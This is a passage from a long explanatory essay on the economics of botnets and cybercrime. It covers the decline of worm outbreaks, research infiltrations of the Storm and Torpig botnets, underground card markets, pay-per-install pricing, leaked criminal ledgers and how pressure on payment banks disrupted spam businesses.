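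In August 2004, Service Pack 2 switched on the Windows firewall, which made it harder for worms to reach computers whose owners had done nothing. If the firewall was the main cause of the shift, network worms and bots that spread the same way should have declined soon afterwards, while attacks through email and websites continued. That is roughly what happened. Symantec's bot count fell sharply in the second half of 2004, and Sachs told Naraine in July 2005 that the update had "served the purpose" against big worms.

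But Sachs also thought the botnet threat had become more serious in the previous six months, and he attributed the absence of worms partly to the profit motive, saying there was "no value in it for the bad guys". The firewall came too late to explain Sobig or the other commercial worms of 2003. It also hindered botmasters less than it hindered writers of loud worms, because a worm that needs a million victims in a day depends on open network ports, whereas a botmaster content with 50,000 can find them by email or among people who haven't installed the update.

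If software companies and users had been patching security holes faster, quiet programs that relied on those holes should have suffered along with the loud ones. Bobax is a useful test because it exploited the same two Windows flaws as Blaster and Sasser, though it also spread by email. Ramachandran and Feamster used a record of 117,268 infected addresses that tried to contact Bobax's command server over a day and a half in late April 2005, almost a year after Sasser. Some of these infections must have come by email, but the figure does not suggest that vulnerable computers had become scarce.

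Patching may better explain a later decline. In Smith's counts of new malicious programs, worms began their long decline only in 2007–08. Smith attributes this to patched security holes and better antivirus software. Conficker, one of the last major worm epidemics, peaked in 2008. People therefore kept writing worms in large numbers for several years after the famous outbreaks stopped.

**Arrests and bounties.** Microsoft began offering rewards for information about worm authors in November 2003, and German police arrested the author of Sasser the following May. If fear of prison ended the outbreaks, people writing worms for fame should have stopped, and criminals should have become more cautious or fewer. The outbreaks did end around the time of the arrest, and closer to it than to Service Pack 2. But there was only one arrest, and Service Pack 2 brought a new firewall three months later,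 so the two effects can't be separated, and criminal use of bots grew throughout.

*The Economics of Computer Hacking* (Leeson and Coyne, 2005) models how punishment affects people who hack for money and people who hack for fame. For those who hack for money, a higher risk of punishment reduces the supply of hacking and raises the pay of those who remain. Hackers who seek fame do more when their peers applaud more, and the peers applaud more when there is more hacking to admire. If these hackers respond only moderately to applause, punishment reduces hacking. If they respond very strongly, Leeson and Coyne's diagram shows harsher penalties leading to more hacking.

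They considered this unlikely because each additional hack takes more effort. It is also doubtful because feedback that strong would make the balance between hacking and applause unstable. A small drop in hacking would reduce the applause, which would reduce hacking further.

Leeson and Coyne had no data on whether the arrests and bounties worked, and fame, the motive they assumed, is hard to confirm. None of the more than 200 hackers surveyed at two American conventions in July 2000 gave fame as their reason for hacking. Leeson and Coyne pointed to many other accounts in which hackers did seek recognition, and warned that hackers are notorious for misleading researchers.

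Growth in online shopping, banking and advertising should have produced a gradual rise in programs that steal card details or send advertisements. The reports from 2002 to 2005 match this well. This explanation is hardly an alternative to the profit model, because online commerce helps determine y. It also doesn't explain why anyone would stop writing worms for fame, unless the same people moved into paid work. Linford's remarks suggest that some did, but nobody counted how many.

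The evidence suggests that the rise of quiet botnets and the abrupt end of global worm outbreaks had different causes. Commerce, blacklists and a market for access made quiet botnets profitable, and this was under way before Service Pack 2. The firewall in that update, perhaps with some help from arrests, better explains why the outbreaks ended.

### Where the theory stops

Keeping malware quiet is more profitable only if a lost bot is hard to replace. Putman and colleagues estimate that reinfecting a device costs about nine cents, the midpoint of quoted prices for pay-per-install. In this criminal service, customers pay a fee per thousand infected computers on which their program is installed. The nine cents works out to almost five cents per day if the device stays infected for 2 days, and less than a tenth of a cent per day if it stays infected for 100.

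Some devices are even easier to recover. Mirai, which infects web cameras and similar equipment, disappears when the owner restarts the device, but the security hole remains and the botmaster can usually retake the device almost immediately. Putman and colleagues call their cost estimates for such botnets speculative. If the estimates are about right, botmasters who use cameras and routers have much less reason to be quiet than those who depend on personal computers, which would help explain why they launch such enormous floods.

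The model also leaves out harm to other people, which affects a botmaster's profit only through the expected punishment. Machine-days measure what the botmaster can sell, but they are a poor measure of damage. In the invented example, the quiet botnet has more machine-days to send spam or steal passwords, but the loud worm might stop flights within the hour.

Finally, some attackers want the damage itself. In March 2004 an unknown author released Witty, a worm with no significant bugs that damaged the computers it infected. A botmaster who did this would be destroying a source of income. But how long a machine stays infected (T) hardly matters to an attacker who wants to hurt as many victims as possible before anyone can react. Speed matters much more, so such an attacker carefully engineers the program to be faster and more destructive.

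## What researchers measured from inside working botnets

The profit model depends on figures that normally only a botmaster has, such as how many machines are working and how much money they bring in. In 2008 and 2009, two groups of academics obtained some of these figures by infiltrating working botnets. One group altered spam as it passed through Storm, a botnet that advertised an online pharmacy. The other controlled Torpig, which stole passwords and card numbers, for ten days.

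### The ethics of infiltration

The researchers who tracked botmasters' chat channels in 2005 and 2006 mostly listened. Altering a botmaster's orders, or answering the bots in the botmaster's place, reveals far more, but it involves the researchers in an ongoing crime. The victims haven't agreed to take part in the research, and most don't know their computers are infected.

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, defended their Storm experiment by arguing that it could only reduce harm. Their machines relayed orders to send spam but sent no spam themselves, and the bots would otherwise have received the same orders by another route. People who clicked on an altered link reached a harmless website instead of a criminal one. This is a good answer to the charge of spreading spam, but it doesn't address consent, since the visitors didn't know they were taking part in a study.

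The Torpig experiment was more delicate because the bots sent the researchers real passwords. In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) made it a rule to minimise harm to the victims and to collect enough information to warn them. They acknowledged each bot's message so that it wouldn't move on to an address the criminals already owned. They never sent instructions, even ones that might have stopped the attacks on bank customers, because an unforeseen side effect could have hit a critical machine such as a hospital server.

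In a later article, *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2011) explained that they had not sought an ethics board's approval beforehand because they hadn't planned to study people. They obtained it after realising that they were collecting personal information. They had also decided against ordering the bots to uninstall the program, again for fear of side effects, so the criminals regained control of the infected machines when the experiment ended.

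### How Storm's bots found their orders

Most botnets of the time relied on a central server, as Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008) noted. Storm had three layers. Worker bots sent the spam, and proxy bots passed messages between the workers and a handful of master servers, which the botmaster probably managed directly. A newly infected computer tested whether other machines on the internet could reach it. If so, it could become a proxy. Otherwise, it became a worker.

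A worker then had to find a proxy, although proxies constantly came and went. Storm solved this with a peer-to-peer network, in which the bots store and look up information without a central directory. In *Storm*, Enright, Voelker and colleagues compare it to people who each pick a random number from 1 to 100 and line up in order. To leave a note, a person puts it in a numbered envelope and gives copies to the people whose numbers are closest to the envelope's. Someone looking for envelope 34 might start by asking person 71, who knows 51 and 56. Those two know 30 and 37, who know nobody closer, so 30 and 37 must have the envelope if it exists. Nobody needs a list of the whole line, and the note survives if one holder leaves.

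Storm's bots looked up the addresses of proxies in records stored under numbers from 0 to 2¹²⁸ − 1. Each bot calculated these numbers from the date, with 32 possible numbers for each day. It also used the numbers for the previous and next days, so that bots around the world could find one another even when their dates differed.

This arrangement protected the directory from seizure, but the master servers still issued all the orders. The peer-to-peer network also couldn't check who its members were, so outsiders could join by following its rules or put false entries in the directory by breaking them.

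### Altering the spam

Kanich and colleagues infected eight virtual machines with Storm and made them reachable from the internet, so that they became proxies. A gateway stopped the machines from attacking anyone and let the researchers read and change the messages passing through.

When a worker contacted one of these proxies for emails to send, the master server replied with a template, a list of recipients and "dictionaries" of words and links to fill the gaps in the template, which made each message slightly different. The researchers replaced the links with links to their own websites and added their own test addresses to the recipient lists. The worker then sent the emails and reported which ones mail servers had accepted. The researchers deleted successful deliveries to their test addresses from these reports so that the botmaster wouldn't notice.

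One of the websites copied Storm's pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page before they could enter a name or card number. The other imitated the electronic-postcard site that Storm used to spread, but replaced Storm with a harmless program that sent one short signal to the researchers and closed.

Many of the visitors were automated programs run by security companies and other researchers. Kanich and colleagues excluded visitors that behaved like such programs, for example by loading no images or following links from several different emails. These programs accounted for only about a tenth of the addresses that visited the pharmacy, but they made 87% of the page requests.

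### 28 sales from 350 million emails

The pharmacy campaign ran from 21 March to 15 April 2008. The researchers also followed two shorter campaigns that Storm used to recruit new bots, one with postcards and one for April Fools' Day.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails assigned to bots | 347,590,389 | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
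| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

Mail servers rejected about three-quarters of the pharmacy emails, and spam filters then hid most of the rest. One visitor in 376 tried to buy something, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails. The recruiting campaigns converted a much larger share of their visitors, with roughly one in twelve running the program.

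Blacklists played a large part in these losses. Of 40,864 workers that sent delivery reports, 81% appeared on a blacklist the researchers monitored. Most were listed before the researchers saw them receive any spam to send. The rest were added after a median of an hour and a half, so an unlisted spam bot lost much of its value within hours. Storm's operators responded by recruiting bots in large numbers, and the researchers estimated that the recruiting campaigns could bring in between 3,500 and 8,500 new bots a day.

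The 28 orders, all but one for male-enhancement products, would have been worth $2,731.88, or about $105 a day over 26 days. The researchers estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers, which implies roughly $7,000 a day for the whole botnet. The campaign was active on only 19 of those days, so it would have earned an average of about $9,500 per active day. Spamming at that rate all year would bring in some $3.5 million. Joshua Corman of IBM had been widely quoted as saying that Storm's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day", so the estimate, though substantial, was far below his claim.

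An estimate based on 28 sales is rough. If the buyers acted independently, a count of 28 is compatible with a true average from about 19 to 40, which would put the daily income between about $4,700 and $10,100. The 1.5% share is also uncertain. If the true share was 1%, the estimate of $7,000 a day would rise to $10,500, and if it was 2%, it would fall to $5,250. The researchers also could not tell how many of the 28 buyers would have completed the payment. They warned others not to apply their rates to different campaigns.

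Records that hackers leaked from SpamIt, a pharmacy affiliate programme, suggest a lower income. In them, a spammer called Severa made $438,000 in sales over three years, or about $400 a day, according to Krebs on Security (2012), which later identified Severa as Storm's creator. This figure covers only one account with one programme, so Storm may have earned more elsewhere.

### Whether the spammers ran their own botnet

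Kanich and colleagues used the same figures to work out who was behind the pharmacy emails. They cited reports that spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails. At $80, sending 347.6 million would have cost about $27,800, roughly ten times what the sales brought in. The spammer probably also had to share the revenue with an affiliate programme, and if the programme kept half, the cost would have been about twenty times the spammer's income.

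The gap is too large to be due to chance, because a customer paying $80 per million emails would have needed about 285 sales to cover the cost of sending. Charging only for emails that a mail server accepted would make more of a difference. It would reduce the bill to about $6,600, which is still more than twice the revenue.

Yet the pharmacy spam kept coming, so somebody presumably found it profitable. The researchers suggested that Storm's operators were sending it themselves. An operator who already has the bots pays almost nothing to send another million emails. The main expense is building and maintaining the software, which the researchers guessed took the equivalent of two or three good programmers.

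Other evidence suggested that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaigns themselves. The pharmacy emails and the recruiting emails went to almost the same mix of email providers, and both used addresses that Storm had collected from its victims' hard drives. Only the owners had a reason to run the recruiting campaigns. Storm's smaller campaigns showed neither feature, so they may have been paid work for other people.

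Some observers at the time disagreed. Danchev (2008), a security blogger, wrote that customers who had bought access to parts of Storm were sending the pharmacy spam. The Register (2008) reported findings by the email security firm IronPort that did not fully match either account. IronPort said the people behind Storm supplied the website designs, card processing, deliveries and customer support, and recruited spamming partners on commissions of up to 40%.

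Later evidence links the botnet to one man but doesn't settle who sent this campaign. The US Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Peter Levashov*, names Levashov as an operator of Storm and two later botnets. Krebs on Security (2021) identifies him as Severa and reports that he leased his botnets to others, including one on which customers could advertise male-enhancement drugs for $200 per million emails. At Storm's sales rate, those customers would have taken in less than $8 per million emails. Customers may still have paid that price, either because they expected far better sales than Storm's or because they misjudged the investment. The overlap in mailing lists is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the operators ran the main pharmacy campaign and also rented out some of their bots.

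### Taking over Torpig

Torpig was a Trojan installed by another program, Mebroot. Criminals altered legitimate websites to silently attack visitors' browsers and install Mebroot, which started before Windows and evaded most antivirus software. Mebroot then downloaded Torpig and inserted it into browsers, email programs and other software. Every twenty minutes, Torpig uploaded the data it had collected.

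When a victim visited one of about 300 banking and other financial websites, Torpig could also insert a form requesting, for example, a card number and social security number. The page had the bank's design, and the browser showed the correct address and a padlock, so even an attentive customer had little chance of noticing the fraud.

Torpig's bots found their server by computing domain names from the date. Each bot first computed a name from the week and the year, and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz. If none of them worked, it computed another name from the day's date and tried the same three endings. If those also failed, it used a few addresses stored in its configuration file. If defenders blocked one name, the botmasters could register the next one and keep operating.

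The method's weakness is that anyone who works out the formula can also compute next week's names. Registering a name cost $5 to $10 a year, but Torpig's controllers hadn't registered all of theirs in advance, so Stone-Gross and colleagues bought the .com and .net names for the three weeks starting on 25 January 2009. A botmaster can make this too expensive by generating more names. Newer variants of the Conficker worm computed 50,000 a day, and registering all of Conficker's names would have cost at least $91 million a year.

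Owning the domain names was enough because Torpig bots accepted any server that gave the right kind of reply. The first 359 bots connected on 19 January, nearly a week early, probably because their clocks were wrong.

The researchers had chosen hosting companies known for ignoring complaints, so that nobody would shut down their server. They still lost the .com domain for a while, but data kept arriving through the .net domain. InternetNews' *Researchers Seize Botnet, Peer Into Net’s Dark Side* reported that a bank had complained about the .com domain. Marco Cova, one of the researchers, called the complaint a "good sign" that people were watching.

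On 4 February, Torpig's controllers took the botnet back. They still controlled Mebroot and used it to send every bot a new version of Torpig with a different formula. The researchers didn't know why this had taken the controllers ten days.

### Ten days of stolen data

The Torpig bots sent almost 70 gigabytes of data, including login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions and 1,660 credit and debit card numbers. PayPal accounted for 1,770 of the accounts. Thirty of the card numbers came from one victim who worked from home for a call centre, and they apparently belonged to customers. Torpig copied 38% of the financial logins from passwords saved in the browser, without waiting for the victim to visit the bank's website.

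Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that the stolen data was worth between $83,000 and $8.3 million, using price ranges that Symantec had published for stolen cards and bank accounts. The hundredfold spread comes almost entirely from the price of a bank account, which Symantec put at $10 to $1,000. Nobody observed a sale, so the range describes only what criminals might have received for the data.

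New bank accounts and card numbers kept arriving throughout the ten days, which fits the profit model. But the researchers also counted 49,294 new infections during that time, so some of the new data came from newly infected machines.

Each copy of Torpig carried one of twelve labels, which it included with everything it sent. Copies with different labels behaved the same way. The researchers' best explanation was that the labels identified customers, each of whom received the data from their own share of the victims. So Torpig's operators, like Storm's, seem to have sold access to their botnet.

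Torpig's bots also appeared on blacklists much less often than Storm's. The researchers checked the 10,000 internet addresses that had contacted them most often against a Spamhaus blacklist, and only about 2.4% were flagged for open proxies or spam-related infections. Four-fifths of Storm's workers had been on a blacklist. The two groups used different lists and selected addresses differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large and fits how each botnet made money. A bot that sends spam is visible to thousands of strangers, whereas one that steals passwords only has to communicate with its own server.

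### Why counts of bots disagree

During the ten days, 1,247,642 internet addresses contacted the Torpig server, but only about 182,800 computers were infected. Stone-Gross and colleagues could count computers rather than addresses because each bot sent an identifier, usually derived from the serial number of its hard disk. A few machines shared an identifier, so the researchers combined it with other details, such as the version of Windows. They then removed 114 machines that seemed to belong to other researchers or curious outsiders.

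IP addresses outnumbered infected computers almost seven to one because home computers' addresses keep changing. One computer used 694 addresses in ten days. These changes also made the Honeynet Project's count less accurate. The effect varies so much between countries that it can reverse the ranking of countries by infections. Germany had twice as many addresses as the United States but fewer than half as many infected computers.

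Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of bots, because computers in a home or office often share one public address. In one group that the researchers could examine, 9,336 bots were using 2,753 addresses. Researchers therefore can't divide an address count by a fixed number to get the number of bots.

The length of the count also affects the result. Few computers change address within a single hour, so the hourly number of addresses was only about 1% higher than the number of bots. On average, about 49,000 bots were online at once. Torpig's size could be given as 49,000, 183,000 or 1.2 million, all measured figures, but the last is a number of addresses rather than computers.

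Storm was even harder to count. In *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues found that on a typical day a naive count of members' identification numbers would give over 900,000 bots, and a count of internet addresses over 300,000, when the true figure was probably below 40,000. CircleID reported that Enright, a member of the same team, had earlier told a conference that Storm had hundreds of thousands of members, though the botnet may also have shrunk in the meantime.

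Storm's developers had written their own random number generator, and an error in it helped expose the problem. The generator could produce only 32,767 of the 2¹²⁸ possible identification numbers, so nearly all of the 900,000 numbers belonged to something other than a Storm bot. Many came from other researchers, whose programs joined the network under constantly changing numbers or flooded it with fake members. Enright and colleagues repeated a joke from a security conference that large numbers of researchers would still be fighting to measure Storm after it had shrunk to a handful of real bots.

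### How careful the botmasters were

Storm's operators hid their master servers behind layers of proxies and redesigned the network more than once in response to researchers. In October 2007 they began encrypting its messages, but with a single unchanging key that researchers extracted from the program. The worker bots also accepted orders that others had rewritten in transit. Torpig's operators were similarly inconsistent, guarding Mebroot closely but leaving Torpig with weak encryption and unregistered domain names.

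Neither botnet collapsed because of these mistakes. In November 2009, nine months after the takeover, about 50,000 Torpig machines were online at once, and Stone-Gross and colleagues described the botnet as "virtually unscathed". Its operators had adopted stronger encryption by then, though it is unclear whether they did so because of the takeover. They had been careless elsewhere but had protected Mebroot well, and they used it to recover. It is therefore hard to rate a botmaster's operational care on a single scale, and even the worst mistake may matter less than whether the botmaster can recover from it.

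The direct effect of the lapses fits the least-cautious-delegator model poorly, because less operational care led to slightly less harm. Torpig's criminals left domain names unregistered and so did not receive ten days of stolen data. Storm's orders were unprotected, so 541 people ran a harmless program instead of the real one. This was partly luck, since a rival criminal could have exploited the same openings without helping the victims.

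Two botnets can't show how an operator's carefulness relates to harm in general. Both were large, profitable and run by people with little regard for their victims, so the studies offer no comparison with a botnet run by a careless amateur. Both studies also took place years after the shift of 2004, so they can illustrate that shift but can't establish when it happened.

These measurements, too, are biased towards badly defended botnets. Kanich (2012), in *Characterizing Internet Scams through Underground Infrastructure Infiltration*, acknowledged that this kind of work exploits weaknesses in the criminals' security. For example, researchers could read everything Torpig stole, but no public tool could decrypt the traffic of Mebroot, the program that had installed it.

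## Criminal market records and estimates of cost

The researchers who infiltrated Storm and Torpig could see what the bots did, but mostly had to guess who was paying whom. Records of criminal trade provide some of the missing information. Some are public advertisements, and others are leaked private accounts. The advertisements and the accounts give very different impressions of how much money criminals made.

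### Advertisements in an open chat market

*An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (Franklin, Paxson and colleagues, 2007) studied a chat channel for criminals that ran in parallel on several IRC networks. The logs cover seven months of 2006 and contain over 13 million public messages from 113,000 nicknames. People advertised bank logins, stolen card numbers, mailing lists and the services of "cashiers", who turn a stolen account into cash. About 5% of messages were offers of hacked computers and roughly 2% were requests for them. Someone planning to steal passwords with a fake bank page could buy victims' email addresses, a tool for emailing them and a hacked machine to host the page, each from a different seller.

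The researchers also estimated how much the traders might have stolen. They found 87,143 distinct card numbers that passed the arithmetic check built into every real card number. Multiplying these by $427.50, the median loss in card fraud cases reported to the Internet Crime Complaint Center in the United States, gave $37 million. Adding the bank balances that sellers had pasted into the channel brought the total to $93 million. The researchers warned that this probably overstated what the posted data was worth, but added that sellers may have kept much more data to themselves. One flaw is that the balances include $15.9 million in mortgages, which are normally debts rather than money that could be stolen.

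It was also hard to tell how much of the data was real. The researchers looked up 181 card numbers in a commercial database of stolen cards and found 51% of them. When they did the same with about 3% of the social security numbers, they found one match.

The channel's administrators seem to have cheated their users. The channel had an automated service for looking up a card's credit limit, but the service's source code computed an answer from the card number alone. Traders submitted 25,696 different card numbers to it, about a quarter of all those in the logs. The researchers suspected that the administrators ran the service to collect the numbers.

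The logs also leave out the private messages in which buyers and sellers settled the details. Schneier on Security's *Understanding the Black Market in Internet Crime* (2007) called the data extremely noisy and said the researchers had no way to cross-check it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Thoughts on "Internet Miscreants"* praised the paper but noted that it didn't explain how the channels were chosen. The prices are uncertain too, since the paper's examples put the cost of 1,000 hacked computers in January 2006 at $100,000 in one place and $10,000 in another. In ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011), Savage, one of the paper's four authors, called the analysis "shallow" and said "there was quite a bit we got wrong", though it had turned the group towards studying the economics of crime.

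### Why an open market attracts cheats

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio argued that such channels were mostly places where beginners got robbed. They noted that sellers asked as little as 50 cents for a card number that could supposedly yield $2,000. If the card was that valuable, they reasoned, the seller should have used it or found a partner willing to do so for less than 99% of the proceeds.

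"Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver" argued that the channels where stolen card numbers were sold were a "market for lemons", a term from a classic economics paper about used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then stay away, which lowers the average further. A buyer of stolen card numbers is in a worse position, because the seller may send nothing or sell the same number to ten other people, and the buyer is unlikely to report it to the police.

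Herley and Florêncio illustrated the effect with a small calculation. Let q be the share of cards on offer that come from cheats. Suppose that a working card yields $35 on average, that the price is $3.50, and that buyers want to double their money because of the risk. Buyers will then pay $3.50 only if

35 × (1 − q) = 7, so q = 0.8.

If buyers purchase 1,000 stolen cards at $3.50 each, cheats receive $2,800 and honest sellers $700. The figures are invented, but the example shows that a very low price may mean that most of the cards on offer are worthless, rather than that there is a glut of valuable ones.

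If this is right, advertisements are a poor guide to the size of the trade. Symantec had calculated that the asking prices of all the cards it saw on offer totaled $163 million, and put the cards' potential worth at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio assumed instead that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money. Their estimate was $82 million, which they still considered high. None of the studies they reviewed had documented a completed sale.

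They inferred that the underground economy had two tiers. Criminals who found a reliable partner would keep dealing with that partner and avoid the open channels, so gangs and regular associates would do the profitable business. Newcomers, and people with goods they couldn't turn into money, would be left to trade with the cheats.

The argument explains the low prices and the fake credit-limit service well. But if it is right, chat logs can't show the profitable tier, so testing the argument requires records of completed trades.

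### Pay-per-install and the Cutwail botnet

People who infect computers for pay-per-install services use a dropper, a small program that fetches and installs whatever the service sends. In *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues studied this market by downloading customers' programs from the services. According to Paxson (2014), in *Combating Internet Attacks By Infiltrating Cybercrime*, they collected more than a million programs from four affiliate programmes in five months, of which 9,000 were distinct. Unlike an advertisement, a download proves that the service was distributing the customer's program, though it doesn't show what the customer paid.

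Thomas and colleagues report that pay-per-install distributed at least 60% of the most prevalent malware families in 2011. IMDEA Software Institute's *Juan Caballero "Outstanding Paper Award" at Usenix Security 2011* (2011) described the finding as applying to "most malware in personal computers". That is a stronger claim, because some families infect far more machines than others, and a family that uses pay-per-install may also spread in other ways.

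The price of an infection depended on the country. A thousand infected computers cost $100–180 in the United States or Britain, $20–160 in the rest of Europe and less than $10 elsewhere. The differences make sense if buyers pay according to the income they expect, since thieves can earn more from card numbers and bank logins stolen in rich countries. The cheaper machines were used for more conspicuous attacks. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of DirtJumper, a program for denial-of-service attacks, which found tens of thousands of infected machines in countries such as India, Thailand and Indonesia. This fits the same explanation, since criminals risk little other income if an attack reveals that these machines are infected.

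At these prices, a bot used for click fraud, or faking clicks on advertisements, would have paid for itself much faster than one used for spam. ZeroAccess, a click-fraud botnet, took in about $100,000 a day from an estimated 1.9 million computers, or about five cents per computer. An American computer bought for 18 cents would cover its price in four days at that rate. Herley and Florêncio calculated that Storm's pharmacy spam earned about 50 cents per computer per year. At that rate, the same computer would take more than four months to cover its price, and a one-cent computer would take about a week. These figures are rough because they apply a botnet's average income to computers in very different countries, but they suggest that spammers had good reason to buy cheap computers or to infect computers themselves.

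In a more respectable version of the business that developed later, software companies openly pay to have their products bundled with other downloads. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* found that developers of programs such as browser hijackers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation. Commercial pay-per-install networks accounted for over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware.

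The Cutwail botnet provides evidence that criminals rented botnets from one another. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, describes Cutwail from the botmaster's side, after the researchers temporarily disrupted it in 2010. The security news site Dark Reading reported that Cutwail's operators leased it to groups sending spam for online pharmacies, password theft, property scams and the recruitment of "money mules", people who pass on stolen funds. So the Storm researchers' conclusion that a botnet's owners were advertising a pharmacy for themselves doesn't hold for every spam botnet. Leasing to established groups still fits Herley and Florêncio's theory, provided the operators and their customers dealt with each other repeatedly.

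Cutwail had an average of 121,336 internet addresses online per day. flyingpenguin's *The Underground Spam Economy* quotes the researchers' estimate that its operators may have spent $1,500 to $15,000 at regular intervals to maintain and expand the botnet, if they bought their infections instead of making them. That is about $12 to $124 per thousand addresses, which covers most of the range of pay-per-install prices. After the disruption, Cutwail grew back to about 100,000 bots. Holz told Dark Reading that when researchers take a botnet down, its operators "go rent new ones and infect more people".

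### Leaked ledgers

The best evidence about income comes from businesses whose financial records were leaked. A feud between the payment company ChronoPay and GlavMed, a pharmacy affiliate programme, exposed a large amount of this data. In a 2012 study of leaked pharmacy records, McCoy and colleagues examined more than a million customer transactions. Thomas and colleagues report that one of the organisations had gross sales of over $65 million a year.

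More than 30% of the pharmacies' revenue came from repeat customers. The pharmacies sold illegally and advertised through hijacked computers, but many buyers evidently got something they wanted, since people who receive nothing rarely order again. Some even looked for the advertisements. A separate study attributed 20% to 40% of revenue from email-advertised drugs to customers who had opened their junk folder and clicked on a link there.

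Kanich and colleagues also estimated sales at ten affiliate programmes without leaked records. They explain that many programmes numbered their orders in sequence, so someone who placed two orders a week apart and received the numbers 5,000 and 6,000 could infer that the programme had handled about a thousand orders in between. Estimating revenue from the order count requires assuming an average price, so the result is less certain than a figure from a ledger, but the method doesn't depend on which businesses' records leak.

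Another set of leaked records covers fake antivirus software. These programs displayed warnings that a computer was full of viruses and offered a year's protection for $60–80, which they did not provide. Logs from some of the largest affiliate programmes show that 2.2% of people who saw the warnings paid, for a total of about $130 million between 2008 and 2010. The operators also gave refunds, usually on between 3% and 8.5% of sales, and adjusted the rate to keep customers' complaints to their banks below the level at which the payment company would close the account.

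The ledgers partly answer Herley and Florêncio's objection. They show completed sales worth tens of millions of dollars, so computer crime was certainly profitable for some people. But these sales were to the public, while the objection concerned criminals selling to one another in open channels. A pharmacy's accounts can't show whether a card number advertised for 50 cents was usable. The ledgers fit the two-tier theory, because the documented profits come from organised businesses. They are also biased towards successful programmes, because nobody fights over the accounts of failed ones.

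Most affiliates who advertised for these programmes probably earned little. Thomas and colleagues write that the majority in a programme may be completely ineffective.

### Which revenue figures to trust

Thomas and colleagues collected eleven estimates of criminal revenue and marked seven as coming from government or industry sources whose methods are unknown. They warned that these might be too high. All the figures are revenue before the criminals' own costs.

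| Source of income | Estimated revenue | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam-advertised drugs | $12–92 million | 2007–2010 | Leaked records |
| Fake antivirus | $130 million | 2008–2010 | Leaked records |
| Imitation luxury goods | $68 million | 2013–2014 | Researchers' estimate |
| ZeroAccess (click fraud) | $36 million | 2013 | Researchers' estimate |
| DNS Changer (click fraud) | $14 million | 2007–2011 | Police or industry, method unknown |
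| CryptoLocker (ransomware) | $3 million | 2013–2014 | Police or industry, method unknown |
| Zeus (bank theft) | $70 million | 2009–2010 | Police or industry, method unknown |
| Stock price manipulation | $120 million | 2008–2013 | Police or industry, method unknown |
| Advance-fee ("Nigerian") scams | $200 million | 2006 | Police or industry, method unknown |
| Cash machine withdrawals | $45 million | One day | Police or industry, method unknown |
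| Resale of stolen cards | $300 million | Unknown–2013 | Police or industry, method unknown |

Apart from the figure for fake antivirus, the three largest figures were all estimated by unknown methods. Two of them, for stolen cards and advance-fee scams, also cover crimes that don't require a botnet. A thief can copy cards at a shop till, and much of an advance-fee scam is a person writing letters to the victim.

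Some of the smaller figures are doubtful too. CryptoLocker encrypted victims' files and demanded $100–400 for the key. Media reports said that it had hit over 500,000 people and that 1.3% of them had paid. About 6,500 payments would total at most $2.6 million, slightly less than the $3 million in the same reports. The researchers' own estimates also involve assumptions, such as the $68 million for luxury goods, which is based on a single supplier that delivered over 28,000 items a month at an assumed price of $200 each.

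Leaks and measurements support revenue estimates of tens of millions of dollars a year for the most successful operations. Adding up the table would not give the size of the criminal economy, because the figures cover different periods, the list is incomplete and some of the money may appear twice, for example when one criminal sells stolen cards and another uses them.

### The banks that handled spam payments

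A business that sells to the public by credit card needs a bank to accept the payments. Botmasters can replace infected computers and web addresses within days, but a bank account for an illegal pharmacy is much harder to get.

*Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko and colleagues, traced spam from the email to the payment and found that three banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam links. Over about three months, the researchers followed 346 million spam links to 54,000 domains. The sites on those domains used only 968 page designs, most of them belonging to 30 affiliate programmes. To identify the banks, the researchers had to make purchases. Savage told ;login: that getting the university's permission to buy from criminals by credit card took at least a year. They then tried prepaid cards from a local supermarket, until a change in anti-money-laundering rules stopped the cards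 from working abroad. Eventually a card company agreed to issue them new cards on demand and to identify the bank behind each sale.

According to Thomas and colleagues, a later study by McCoy and colleagues found that 25 banks served all 40 leading affiliate programmes. The most popular banks were in Azerbaijan, Latvia and Mauritius. They charged fees of 10–20% and held back a fifth of the money for one to three months in case customers disputed the charges. Some programmes disguised drug sales as sales of groceries or cosmetics to avoid the banks' suspicion.

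In 2011 and 2012, companies whose products the spammers were selling or imitating began to exploit this weakness by making test purchases, identifying the bank that handled the payment and complaining to the card network. The bank would then drop the affiliate programme. A complaint required only one purchase, but the programme had to persuade another bank to take it on and could lose over $1 million in seized funds. Persistent complaints disrupted payments for months at a time. One leading affiliate wrote in Russian on a criminal forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

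The programmes responded by screening out test buyers and dropping the brands that complained. This limited the damage, but the programmes lost sales when they dropped a popular product.

Attacks on other parts of the business had shorter-lived effects. In 2008, network operators disconnected McColo, a hosting company used by some of the largest botnets. Spam fell by over 35%, but recovered over the next five months as spammers moved their control servers elsewhere. The MegaD botnet was operating as before within a month of its takedown. When Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before their sellers could deliver them to spammers, the sellers had new stock within two weeks. In the profit model, a takedown shortens every bot's life, but the botmaster can buy replacements through pay-per-install services, which had no equivalent for replacing banks.

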